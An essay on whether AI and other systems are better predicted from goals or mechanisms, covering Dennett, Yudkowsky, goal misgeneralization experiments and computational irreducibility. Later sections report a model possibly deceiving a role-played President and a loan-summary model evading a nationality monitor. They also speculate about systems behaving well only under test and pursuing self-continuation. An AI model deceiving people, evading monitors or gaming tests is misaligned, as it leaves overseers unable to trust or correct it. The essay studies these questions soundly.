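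The crossover can depend on who is predicting and still be objective. Whether a given predictor will do better with goals on a given question is a matter of fact, and the Martians could work out for themselves that humans would be foolish to predict each other from particles. Dennett says much the same in *True Believers*, where he argues that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is perfectly objective. However, there is a separate fact for each predictor and question, and his reply gives no reason to think that the crossover always falls at the same level of capability.

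A defender of the threshold could argue that the Martians are impossible and only real predictors count. Dennett gives some support for this with an example. If the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid KGB agent, anyone could predict that the President would dismiss him and that editorials would follow, but no practical extension of physics or biology we can imagine could predict this. Perhaps, then, every real predictor is on the same side of the crossover when predicting humans. This is plausible, but the reason is that people and societies are so hard to calculate. Nobody can trace a clam atom by atom either, and Dennett says the intentional stance also works on clams, which stay shut until they are "convinced" that danger has passed.

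Better science won't necessarily make goals less useful either. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so superior that people will stop explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett grants that a detailed enough neuroscience would predict more, but doubts it would be worth the trouble. Hochstein compares intentional psychology to models of water flowing through pipes. We know that water consists of molecules, but the best predictions come from treating it as a continuous fluid. He thinks intentional psychology also leaves out the parts and works well within a normal range of conditions, even if someone has a full account of the mechanism.

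### Yudkowsky's conditions for treating a system as an optimiser

Long before the book with Soares, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how strongly a system steers the world. Suppose we know which outcomes it prefers. We count the possible outcomes that are at least as good, by its preferences, as the one it achieved, and see how small a share of all outcomes they are:

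optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation gives about 20 bits to a system that hits a target random choice would hit once in a million tries. But any outcome is the best one according to some set of preferences, so he adds conditions for when it makes sense to view something as an optimiser.

One condition is that stating the system's goal and how powerful it is must shorten the total description of what happens. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking sequence. We could say that a mind wanted exactly this sequence, but stating that goal takes 30 bits, the same as stating the sequence itself, so the description gets no shorter. If we don't know the goal in advance, we must also use some of our evidence to infer it, and knowing the goal must improve our predictions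 enough to make up for that.

There must also be no better description that doesn't mention goals. "The coin wants to come up heads" perfectly predicts a coin that always lands heads, but so does "the coin always comes up heads". According to Yudkowsky, explaining a system as an optimiser is better than explaining its mechanism when we can disturb the system so much that we can't predict its intermediate steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. For example, if you put a chair between a robot vacuum cleaner and its charging dock, you may not know which way it will go round, but you can predict that it will get to the dock.

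Yudkowsky points out that these last two conditions are epistemic, meaning they depend on what the observer knows and can work out. He accepts the Martian case, saying that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to take the intentional stance towards a human, because it could model our brains like the moving parts of a machine.

His conditions imply that goals may be the best way for one observer to predict a system but not for another, which is hard to reconcile with an absolute threshold for prediction. For a fixed observer, greater capability helps a system meet the conditions, which fits the relative threshold that Vingean agency describes.

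A thought experiment by McGregor and Chrisley shows how much can depend on what the observer finds easy to describe. A ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops through one of two chutes within five seconds. A blob starts from a fixed place on the floor, and in over 90 percent of trials it ends up under the chute that the ball comes out of, also within five seconds. A scientist knows the blob's top speed, but has no record of its path and doesn't know how it works. She wants to predict which side of the room's centre line it will be on after three seconds, so she reasons backwards from the end. The blob will probably be under the ball's chute two seconds later, and it isn't fast enough to get there from the other side in that time, so at three seconds it is probably already on the same side as the chute.

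The angle and speed of the ball's release reliably determine which chute it takes, so in principle the scientist could predict the blob from those instead. But the slope is so rugged that the angles and speeds that send the ball left form a long list with no visible pattern. "The blob ends up where the ball does" is much shorter than that list. If the ball fell left whenever it started towards the left, a rule about the release would be equally short, and she would have no reason to mention the end state. The same would be true if she could see a pattern in the list that other people can't, even though the blob would be no different.

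They also work out how much the scientist can infer from the end state without knowing anything about the blob's insides. Suppose the ball is equally likely to start with "left" or "right" settings, takes the expected chute 99 percent of the time, and has the blob under it at the end 90 percent of the time. The blob can go the wrong way only if the ball takes an unexpected chute or the blob fails to follow it, and at most 11 percent of trials include either failure. Even if all these failures occurred with "left" settings, which make up half the trials, the blob would go left in at least 1 − 0.11/0.5 = 78 percent of "left" trials.

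### Bennett's test, which leaves the observer out

Jonathan Bennett suggests that a goal can identify something the mechanical description leaves out. This suggestion is part of a stricter test, which he calls the unity condition in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. An explanation in terms of a goal is genuine only if it covers a class of the system's behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. A mechanistic generalisation, in his sense, is a rule that links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, perhaps with a few adjustable quantities, such as the direction of a fly.

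A thermostat fails the test. We can say that it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees, or that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. Because the second description covers the same behaviour without mentioning a goal, Bennett thinks it should replace the first, which he considers false even if it is sometimes interesting.

An animal that hunts rabbits passes the test. It might hear, smell or glimpse a rabbit, and respond by running, digging, swimming or keeping still. Only the goal unites the sensations, which are all evidence that the animal can do something to get a rabbit, and the movements, which are all likely to get one. The goal also lets us predict that the animal will go after a particular rabbit *somehow*, which Bennett thinks we couldn't predict from its physiology.

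The philosopher Donald Davidson thought this meant that a creature could stop qualifying as having goals because scientists had discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that the test depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it, so it gives the same answer for humans and Martians. A chameleon whose tongue always follows one simple rule about the fly's position never qualified, even when people found it natural to say that it wanted the fly.

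Bennett later added that a goal supports predictions only if something explains why the system has many mechanisms that serve it. This could be evolution, a designer, or the animal's ability to learn from experience. Otherwise, the mechanisms might serve the same goal by coincidence. Bennett imagines a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. The cities all happen to have a ward system of government, so "Joe hates cities with ward systems" fits every case so far, but it gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next city that has one. When there is an explanation for why an animal's mechanisms serve the same goal, we can expect the animal to hunt rabbits in ways we have never seen it use.

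Bennett's test is principled, but it doesn't provide a capability threshold. A thermostat that kept a room within a thousandth of a degree of its setting would fail the test, while an animal that tried dozens of ways to catch rabbits and almost never caught one would pass. More capable systems probably tend to have more ways of achieving their goals, however. The test is also a matter of degree. Bennett calls goal explanations "so-so" when only a few mechanisms are involved, and he doesn't say exactly how many adjustable quantities one mechanism can have.

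Passing the test also doesn't settle how best to predict a system. In Dennett's Game of Life, one rule governs every cell of the chess player, but this doesn't disqualify it, because the rule applies equally to everything else on the grid and doesn't group the chess moves together. Someone with a fast enough computer should still use the rule to predict the next move. Conversely, someone who can't open a thermostat may have no better way to predict it than from its apparent goal. Bennett accepts that we are entitled to explain things by goals when we don't know the mechanism, but he says it would be a sad day for belief and desire if this were the best justification.

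### Two arguments that agency is relative

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent can only be judged relative to a chosen "reference frame". They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each part depends on a choice by the observer. We can draw the boundary of a person holding a stick to include the stick or leave it out. Which parts of a system count as the source of an action depends on which variables we put in our causal model. Whether a fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs is adaptive depends on whether we count any change in output as adapting or require the rule itself to change.

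They think goals have the same problem. A broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. A mathematical version of this problem arises when inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every action is as good as any other, so this reward fits whatever the agent does. To rule it out, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

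*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises similar doubts about measures of goal-directedness, including the score that MacDermott and colleagues gave their mouse. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all of these. Adding a second mouse makes measurement harder. If one mouse sees the other walking away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move can then depend on how the other reasons, and a modeller has to assume that they are either cooperating or competing before calculating anything.

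The paper argues that looking inside a system doesn't solve the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. The researchers trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and the paper concludes that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights. This is a strong conclusion to draw from two artificial tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations might explain the result.

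### Whether relative means arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, and in one sense it is, since a thermostat's behaviour doesn't tell us where to draw its boundary. But they also suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, which would make the choice depend on evidence. We could reject the frame in which the broken thermostat wants 20 degrees, because it predicts nothing that "the thermostat is stuck" doesn't. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later work.

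A train's speed is relative to a reference frame, such as the platform or another train, but it isn't arbitrary, partly because we have simple rules for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another. We have no such rules for agency. Observers who use different frames can still compare their predictions, though, because whether the blob is left of the line after three seconds doesn't depend on the frame.

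Much of what the crossover depends on is a matter of fact, including how fast the predictor can calculate, how much they know about the mechanism, and how capable the system is. The predictor does choose what to ask and how many errors to accept, but usually for a reason. Someone who has all weekend to place one bet can use Brown's method, while someone who bets every minute is better off using Jones's. Formal measures can make part of this choice explicit by including a penalty for computation.

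Even when two observers agree about all of this, they may interpret the same system differently, and there may be nothing to decide between them. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have each interpreted what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Their interpretations are mostly the same, and both predict her well over the long run, but Brown's implies that she will kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can put his mistake down to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them had identified her real beliefs. They might have been able to tell in advance who would be right if they had known more about what was happening inside Ella, but they would then have been predicting her from her mechanism.

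## The case for never relying on goals alone

Rohin Shah agrees with most of what jbkjr takes from Dennett, including the idea that people call something an agent when treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. But he objects to basing arguments about AI risk on this idea. Someone who warns that an AI will wipe out humanity is predicting something it has never done, in conditions where nobody has observed it. If "agent" only means that goals have predicted the AI's behaviour so far, calling it an agent doesn't explain why they should keep predicting it. Shah thinks the explanation has to come from elsewhere, such as the details of how the system works, trends across earlier systems, or the kinds of solution its training method tends to find (its "inductive biases").

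Another commenter mentions a metal ball that looks like an agent because a magnet controls it. A forecaster who inferred the ball's "goal" from its movements might predict it well until somebody took the magnet away.

jbkjr replies that a model of a system's goals needn't be just a summary of the past. We can require it to predict behaviour in new conditions too. To build a model that does, we would have to make assumptions about the system's architecture and inductive biases, and try to mirror the real causes of its behaviour. Shah agreed with all of this. On their shared view, a forecast can be about goals, but the reason to trust it in new conditions has to come from knowing the mechanism or how the system was produced. This allows prediction from goals at any level of capability, as long as past behaviour isn't the only support for it.

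### A goal for every twitch

Suppose a robot's motors follow a random number generator, so that it twitches left or right every second. Write *h* for everything that has happened so far and *a* for a possible next movement, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is the movement the robot makes after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot scores 1 every second, which is the highest possible score, so it maximises *U*. AI Impacts recounts that Shah argued against inferring goals from coherence by pointing out that even a twitching creature maximises some utility function. If all possible behaviour maximises something, we can't predict anything about what a capable AI will do from learning that it will maximise something. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the point to every object in the universe, since each one maximises a function that gives 1 to the actual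 effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

These functions are useless for forecasting because we can only specify them after we have seen the behavior. After the robot has twitched 100 times, one version of *U* that fits the whole record rewards a twitch to the left next, and another that fits equally well rewards a twitch to the right.

The obvious reply is to refuse to count such goals. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* lists restricting the space of goals as one way to keep the concept of goal-directedness from becoming vacuous. According to the comment on Shah's argument, the question is whether modelling something as a maximiser is a good idea, not whether it is possible. A forecaster can apply this by penalising each goal for its length, as the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy does in a formal measure. *U* then fails for the same reason as Yudkowsky's example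 of a mind that wanted one exact sequence of coin flips.

Preferring short goals deals with the random robot, but two short goals can also lead to different predictions. Suppose another robot twitches constantly. "It wants to twitch now" and "it wants to twitch as many times as it can" are both short, and both fit everything it has done. When its battery runs low, a robot with the first goal would keep twitching until it stops, while a robot with the second would look for a charger. The lengths of the two goals give us little reason to prefer either forecast.

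### Telling a goal from a mistake

Penalizing length also faces a problem identified by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They examined whether a machine could work out what people value by watching them, given that people make systematic mistakes.

A policy π describes a person's behaviour by giving an action for every situation. A reward function *R* gives the value of each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, haste and bias. A planner and a reward function explain the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

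Take a chess player who wins most of her games but often throws away won endgames. The natural explanation is that she wants to win and plays endgames badly. But Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions give several others that fit every move she would ever make:

| Planner | Reward | What this means for the chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and simply moves like this |
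| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | She wants exactly the moves she makes, blunders included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | She hates every move she makes and always picks the worst |
| −*p*, which does with any reward what *p* would do with its opposite | −*R* | She wants to lose, and her endgame blunders are her rare successes |

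The last row works because (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. Any reward function can explain her play, since we can pair it with the planner that ignores it and outputs π.

We might expect simplicity to rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity *K* of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that explains the behaviour also gives us a program for the behaviour, because we can apply the planner to the reward. And we can build the first three pairs in the table from π with a few extra instructions. So for every pair (*p*, *R*) that fits, and each of those three,

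*K*(pair built from π) ≤ *K*(π) + a little ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + a little more.

No explanation can be much simpler than the absurd ones. The reversed pair in the last row is also about as simple as the natural one, since it only adds two minus signs. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language. In a contrived one, the natural explanation could be a single character.)

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the natural explanation of a human being is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want and how they go wrong would have to include such details. The argument for this conjecture is qualitative but plausible. Penalizing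 only the length of the goal would make matters worse, since the shortest goal is to want nothing.

The result is of limited use for forecasting because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every action. Under that assumption, all the explanations give the same forecasts, but their forecasts differ when the planner changes. Suppose the chess player takes lessons and stops making mistakes. She will win more often if she wanted to win, but lose nearly every game if she wanted to lose. The same applies to an AI that its developers are about to make more capable, which is the kind of system people hope to predict from its goals.

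Armstrong and Mindermann's own remedy is to add "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. We can also consider how a machine was made. If a chess program's developers rewarded it for winning, it would be very strange if it had learned to want to lose but almost always failed to. This is a good reply, but it relies on knowing how the program was produced, which Shah said a forecaster would need to know.

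### Goals that come apart in new conditions

Even if we knew that a system made no mistakes, its behaviour could fit several sensible goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of what can then go wrong. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so "get the coin", "go to the wall" and "go right" predicted the same behaviour in every training level.

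When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They then let the agent pass through the end wall, and it did so all 114 times it got there, because it had learned to go right.

Looking inside the agent would not necessarily have helped, because knowing one part of a mechanism can be as misleading as knowing the behaviour. The agent had a part that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward to expect. Many people would look for the agent's goal in the critic. The critic gave the highest value to being at the wall, so a forecaster who relied on it would have expected the agent to stay there.

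The forecaster here is right that the agent has a goal but wrong about which one. In a simpler grid world, Langosco and colleagues used an agent's path to calculate the probability that it was pursuing some target square rather than following a fixed rule. The probability was 0.9999 for an agent that kept going to the target's old position after they had moved the target, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when they changed its starting point. So a forecaster can be almost certain that a system pursues a goal and still be wrong about where it will go.

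One way to find out which goal a system has is to vary its environment. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents pursued the wrong goal. This isn't always enough, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why with a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and the wrong one earn different scores in only a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then falls short of the best average score by at most α. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best score, it can accept this one whenever α is no bigger than ε. In two of their three games, agents trained in the standard way kept the wrong goal until the two goals earned different scores in about 10 percent of levels. In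 the third, about 1 percent was enough.

One proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze will then face more and more mazes in which ignoring it lowers its score. In theory, an agent trained almost perfectly this way will pursue the intended goal near-optimally in every level the adversary could choose. In practice, the most flexible adversary, supplied with the exact best score for each level, largely kept the agent from learning the wrong goal, even when the two goals called for different behavior in only one level in 100,000. Less advanced versions failed when such levels were rare. The method also assumes that developers can train in the levels that matter and score them correctly. It cannot distinguish two goals that differ only in situations outside that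 range.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a similar gap in one of its proofs. The proof constructs a model that matches every observed interaction, then sets the outcomes in unobserved cases to an extreme value.

Another way to choose between goals is to use the system's training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another. They then offered each agent every pair from 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. Nothing in the agents' training determined how they should choose between these objects. But when the researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object it would reach more often in about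 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

That figure alone isn't enough to answer Shah, because the researchers fitted the scores to choices the agents had already made in the new mazes. Brown and Young came closer with a second result. They built a small model of how an agent's preferences change during training, and used it to predict the choices from the sequence of training targets. Its predictions were accurate even for types of training sequence it hadn't been fitted to. Predicting that an agent would pursue only its latest target would have been less accurate, because preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

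So a goal can support forecasts in new conditions if we know enough about where it came from, but that knowledge may have to be quite specific. Brown and Young's agents tended to favour shape over colour. One of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained to find a yellow line, favoured colour instead. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

### What a language model wants

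With language models, it can be hard even to tell what the observed behaviour is evidence of. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* contrasts them with animals whose drives we can guess, and gives several examples from 2025. In one, a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a Secret Service agent guarding documents after a security incident, and had the President ask whether everything was safe. Gemini assured him that it was, but wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing its posture and voice, so it may have been trying to deceive the President or just to write a convincing scene. In scenarios like this, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought it out of character. But when the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to talk it out of this, and concluded that the prompt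 had probably changed what it believed.

The choice between interpretations can affect a forecast. The paper discusses a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been planning to get around the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of being harsher about some people. Without the monitor, a planner might start mentioning nationality openly, but a habit would probably continue as before. The paper tentatively attributes the behaviour to habit because the training task was so narrow, which is again an inference from the training and not from the summaries.

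The paper recommends testing such guesses by changing the situation. For example, if a dog has learned to whine at the door when it only wants to play outside, we can see whether it gives up once its owner is clearly sceptical. This works less well for language models, because changing the prompt to vary one thing may also change what the model believes or start it role-playing.

Two other papers suggest that the problem isn't confined to conversation. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) trained neural networks to infer agents' motivations and belief systems from their actions. Accuracy on belief systems levelled off at 24 percent, and a network with three times as many parameters did worse. The paper attributes this to the same action fitting several internal states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model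 agent in small grid worlds. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key no longer had a use, but it still influenced the agent's behaviour. A prediction based only on the agent's assigned goal would have missed this.

### Whether greater capability helps

Greater capability does weaken the objection that everything has a goal. Unlike the twitching robot, a system that brings about the same outcome from thousands of different starting points, despite obstacles, has a goal that we can state briefly and use to predict much of what it does.

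High capability also weakens part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The natural explanation of a human's behaviour is long because it has to list the human's mistakes. A perfect chess player makes none, so "it wants to win and plays perfectly" is about as short as any explanation of its moves. But the absurd explanations are equally short, including the reversed one, that the player wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing. We could rule out the reversed explanation if we could assume that the player was near-optimal for whatever it wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching an optimal agent in a wide enough class of environments reveals its goal, up to harmless differences of scale. However, the class has to include every way the environment could work, and an agent's behaviour can't by itself show that it is optimal for an unknown goal.

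Capability helps least with distinguishing goals that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent robustly capable in an environment must have learned how that environment works. This would let a forecaster infer a good deal about a capable agent's beliefs. But the proof takes the agent's goal as given, and an agent could know exactly how CoinRun works and still want to go right rather than get the coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that improving such an agent's model of the world could make things worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

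A capable enough system could also make varied tests less informative. The CoinRun agent showed what it had learned as soon as the coin was moved. A system that could recognise a test, and had goals about what happened afterwards, might pursue the intended goal during the test even if its own goals were different.

Still, uncertainty about a system's goal only matters when the possible goals lead to different predictions. Someone who thought the CoinRun agent wanted the coin would have been wrong about where it would stop, but right that it would keep dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles on the way. Similarly, most of the possible goals lead to the intermediate aims Bostrom describes, such as continuing to exist, so predicting those aims usually doesn't require knowing which goal the system has.

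## What prediction from the mechanism costs

A forecaster who distrusts a system's apparent goals can try to predict its behavior from its mechanism instead. This avoids guessing at its goals, but it can take a lot of work. If the work became impossible once systems were capable enough, only goals would be left to predict from, and there would be a good case for a capability threshold. The best-known reason to expect this is computational irreducibility, the lack of any shortcut to a process's exact outcome.

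### Processes without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram developed this idea by studying cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all follow one fixed rule, like the Game of Life. His favourites are simpler, with a single row of cells that are each black or white. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule gives the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255.

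Rule 128 makes a cell black only if the cell and both its neighbours are black, so a stretch of black cells loses one cell at each end at every step. A stretch of 1,001 cells has 1,001 − 2*t* left after *t* steps, so it is down to one cell after 500 steps and gone after 501. We can calculate this without working out the rows in between.

Rule 110 is hardly any more complicated. A white cell takes the colour of its right-hand neighbour, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. But the rows mix regular patterns with random-looking ones, and nobody knows a formula that gives the millionth row from an arbitrary first row. The obvious method is to compute every row before it.

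Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting it takes almost as many steps of computation as the process itself. Such a process is hard to predict even for someone who knows its rule and starting conditions perfectly, unlike chaos, where forecasts go wrong because the starting conditions aren't known exactly. Wolfram's evidence is mostly visual. He shows pictures of cellular automata and remarks that a significant shortcut looks implausible.

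A pattern that looks random can still be predicted without simulating every step. Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row, and from a random first row it keeps producing rows that look random. Yet after 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black in the first row. Comparing those two cells replaces about a million cell updates.

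### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram also has a more general argument. To make general predictions about a system, a predictor has to work out what the system will do before the system does it, and Wolfram thinks this requires more sophisticated computations than the system's own. But his Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that almost every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations of equivalent sophistication. He says scientists have usually assumed instead that their mathematics was far more sophisticated than the natural processes they studied. If the principle is right, a predictor has no such advantage over these systems, and Wolfram concludes that there is no general shortcut for predicting their behaviour. In a later essay, *Can AI Solve Science?*, he applies the same reasoning to AI, which he thinks can't systematically jump ahead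 of irreducible processes any more than people can.

Mathematicians have proved only part of this. Matthew Cook showed that Rule 110 is universal, which means that with the right first row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Alan Turing's work implies that no single method can tell, for every first row, whether the computation will ever finish. Wolfram conjectures that every automaton is universal unless it settles into a constant or oscillating pattern, and that the same is true of natural processes. But mathematicians have proved universality for only a few automata. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, adds that Wolfram doesn't make clear what he means by "as many steps of computation" and gives no formal proof.

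Even if the conjectures are true, equally sophisticated systems can run at different speeds. Someone who runs Rule 110 a thousand times faster than the original will know the millionth row long before the original reaches it, without having found a shortcut. Irreducibility puts a lower limit on how much computation an exact forecast needs, but whether that is too much depends on the predictor, so irreducibility can't set the same threshold for every predictor.

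### How much irreducibility rules out

Tabatabaei Ghomi, a philosopher of science, considers several ways of making irreducibility precise and finds that each rules out much less than people assume.

One argument relies on Turing's result, which rules out a single method that works for every first row of Rule 110. There could still be many methods that each work for a large group of first rows, and scientists don't need one method that predicts everything.

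We can also compare how fast the work grows under different methods. Suppose every bacterium in a dish divides once per generation, none die, and we want to know how many descendants one bacterium has after *n* generations. Counting each new bacterium separately takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions. Doubling the total at each generation takes *n* steps, and calculating 2ⁿ by repeated squaring takes roughly log *n*. For 20 generations, the three methods take 1,048,575 additions, 20 doublings and five multiplications.

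On this account, a process is irreducible if it goes through its steps one by one and no other method requires work that grows more slowly. But growth rates only determine which method is faster in the long run. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes a clumsy doubling program that takes longer than counting each bacterium separately until about the tenth generation. Two programs whose work grows at the same rate can also differ a lot in speed, so the faster one can predict the slower one.

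People have also defined irreducible processes as those whose outcomes are as hard to find as the shortest route that visits each of a list of towns once and returns home. As the list gets longer, every known exact method becomes impractically slow in the worst cases. But fast methods can find routes that are nearly as short, and an amoeba can find reasonable solutions to problems of this kind.

Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out only prediction that works in all cases, over unlimited time, or with perfect precision and certainty. No science meets these standards. Weather forecasters, for example, score their predictions on a scale. On the common Brier score, a perfect forecaster gets 0 and one who is always certain and always wrong gets 2. A forecaster who is right on six days out of ten scores 0.48 if she was 60 percent confident each day and 0.66 if she was 90 percent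 confident. Neither score is close to perfect, but both are better than 2.

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how much easier prediction gets when the forecaster gives up some detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with one coarse cell, and looked for another rule that would predict the coarse cells. Write *A* for one step of the original rule, *B* for one step of the coarse rule and *C* for the change from blocks to coarse cells. For every first row *x* and every number of coarse steps *t*, they required

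*C*(*A*^(*Tt*)(*x*)) = *B*^(*t*)(*C*(*x*)),

where *T* is the number of original steps in one coarse step. In words, running the original and then discarding the detail must give the same result as discarding the detail first and running the coarse rule.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 146, which produces seemingly random rows. Rule 146 makes a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours are black, or if the cell is white and exactly one neighbour is black. To make the coarse version, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. One step of the simple Rule 128 on the blocks then predicts three steps of Rule 146 on the cells.

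This works because, under Rule 146, a stretch of three or more black cells can only come from a stretch that was two cells longer one step earlier. Long stretches therefore shrink by two cells at each step, and new ones never form. If the longest stretch in the first row has 21 cells, there will be no stretches of three or more from the tenth step onwards. We can predict this without following the random-looking detail or supposing that the automaton has a goal.

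Some of the other simplifications are less useful. Rule 110 has a coarse version in which everything turns white after one step, but that only means the pattern white-black-white-black-white can't appear after the first row. As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that had been proved irreducible. The rules with more interesting coarse versions, such as Rule 146, might have exact shortcuts that nobody has found. They found no coarse version of sixteen rules, including Rule 30, and didn't know whether more computing power would have helped.

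Wolfram agrees that irreducible systems have predictable aspects, which he calls pockets of computational reducibility. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton to see whether the network could find such pockets. Given the first half of a new pattern, the network usually continued the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only vaguely right. After a small mistake, its predictions got steadily worse.

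### Irreducibility without capability

A process can be irreducible without being able to do anything useful. Rule 110 is difficult to trace, even though from most first rows it doesn't win games, solve problems or bring about any outcome we could describe as its goal.

Perfect play can be trivial to predict from its mechanism even in games more complex than noughts and crosses. In chess, tables give the result of best play for every position with up to seven pieces, and a program that uses them never makes a mistake in those positions. A forecaster with the same tables can predict the program's next move by looking up the position. Predicting the move from the program's goal would be much harder, because some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves. Computing the tables took an enormous amount of work, but once they exist, each prediction takes little computation.

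The mechanisms of capable systems may usually be hard to trace. But if that difficulty is why goals predict a system better than its mechanism does, the threshold would be one of complexity rather than capability.

Irreducibility also does not clearly favour goals, because a forecast from goals is itself a shortcut. Someone who predicts a chess program's move by looking for a good one, instead of running the program, hopes to get the answer with less computation. If the program's exact moves were irreducible, no shortcut could reliably predict them, including one based on goals. Goals might still predict broad features of the game, such as who wins, but Rule 146 shows that a forecaster can sometimes predict broad features from a mechanism too.

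In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) tries to connect agency to unpredictability more directly. Azadi calls a system autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its current inputs, chooses its actions partly by its own internal logic, and can sense and change its environment. If such a system can pursue arbitrary goals, one could be to imitate a universal computer, using the environment as memory. Azadi concludes that the system must be universal, so no general method can answer every question about what it will eventually do. This would separate agents from other systems in a way that doesn't depend on an observer.

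A thermostat with a timer arguably meets all three conditions for autonomy, but it has far too few internal states to simulate a universal computer. The argument therefore depends mainly on the requirement to pursue *arbitrary* goals, which no actual agent meets. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited computing resources, which real systems don't have. As with Rule 110, the result rules out only a method that works in every case.

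The definition of irreducibility is also faulty. Azadi measures the information needed to get from a process's input to its output by the length of the shortest program that does it. The definition requires this length to be at least the number of steps the process takes, give or take a constant. But the process's own program already produces the output from the input, so the shortest program can't be much longer than that. Rule 110 takes a few lines of code whether it runs for a hundred steps or a billion. The definition therefore excludes every fixed program that can run for an unlimited time, including Rule 110, the example Azadi relies on.

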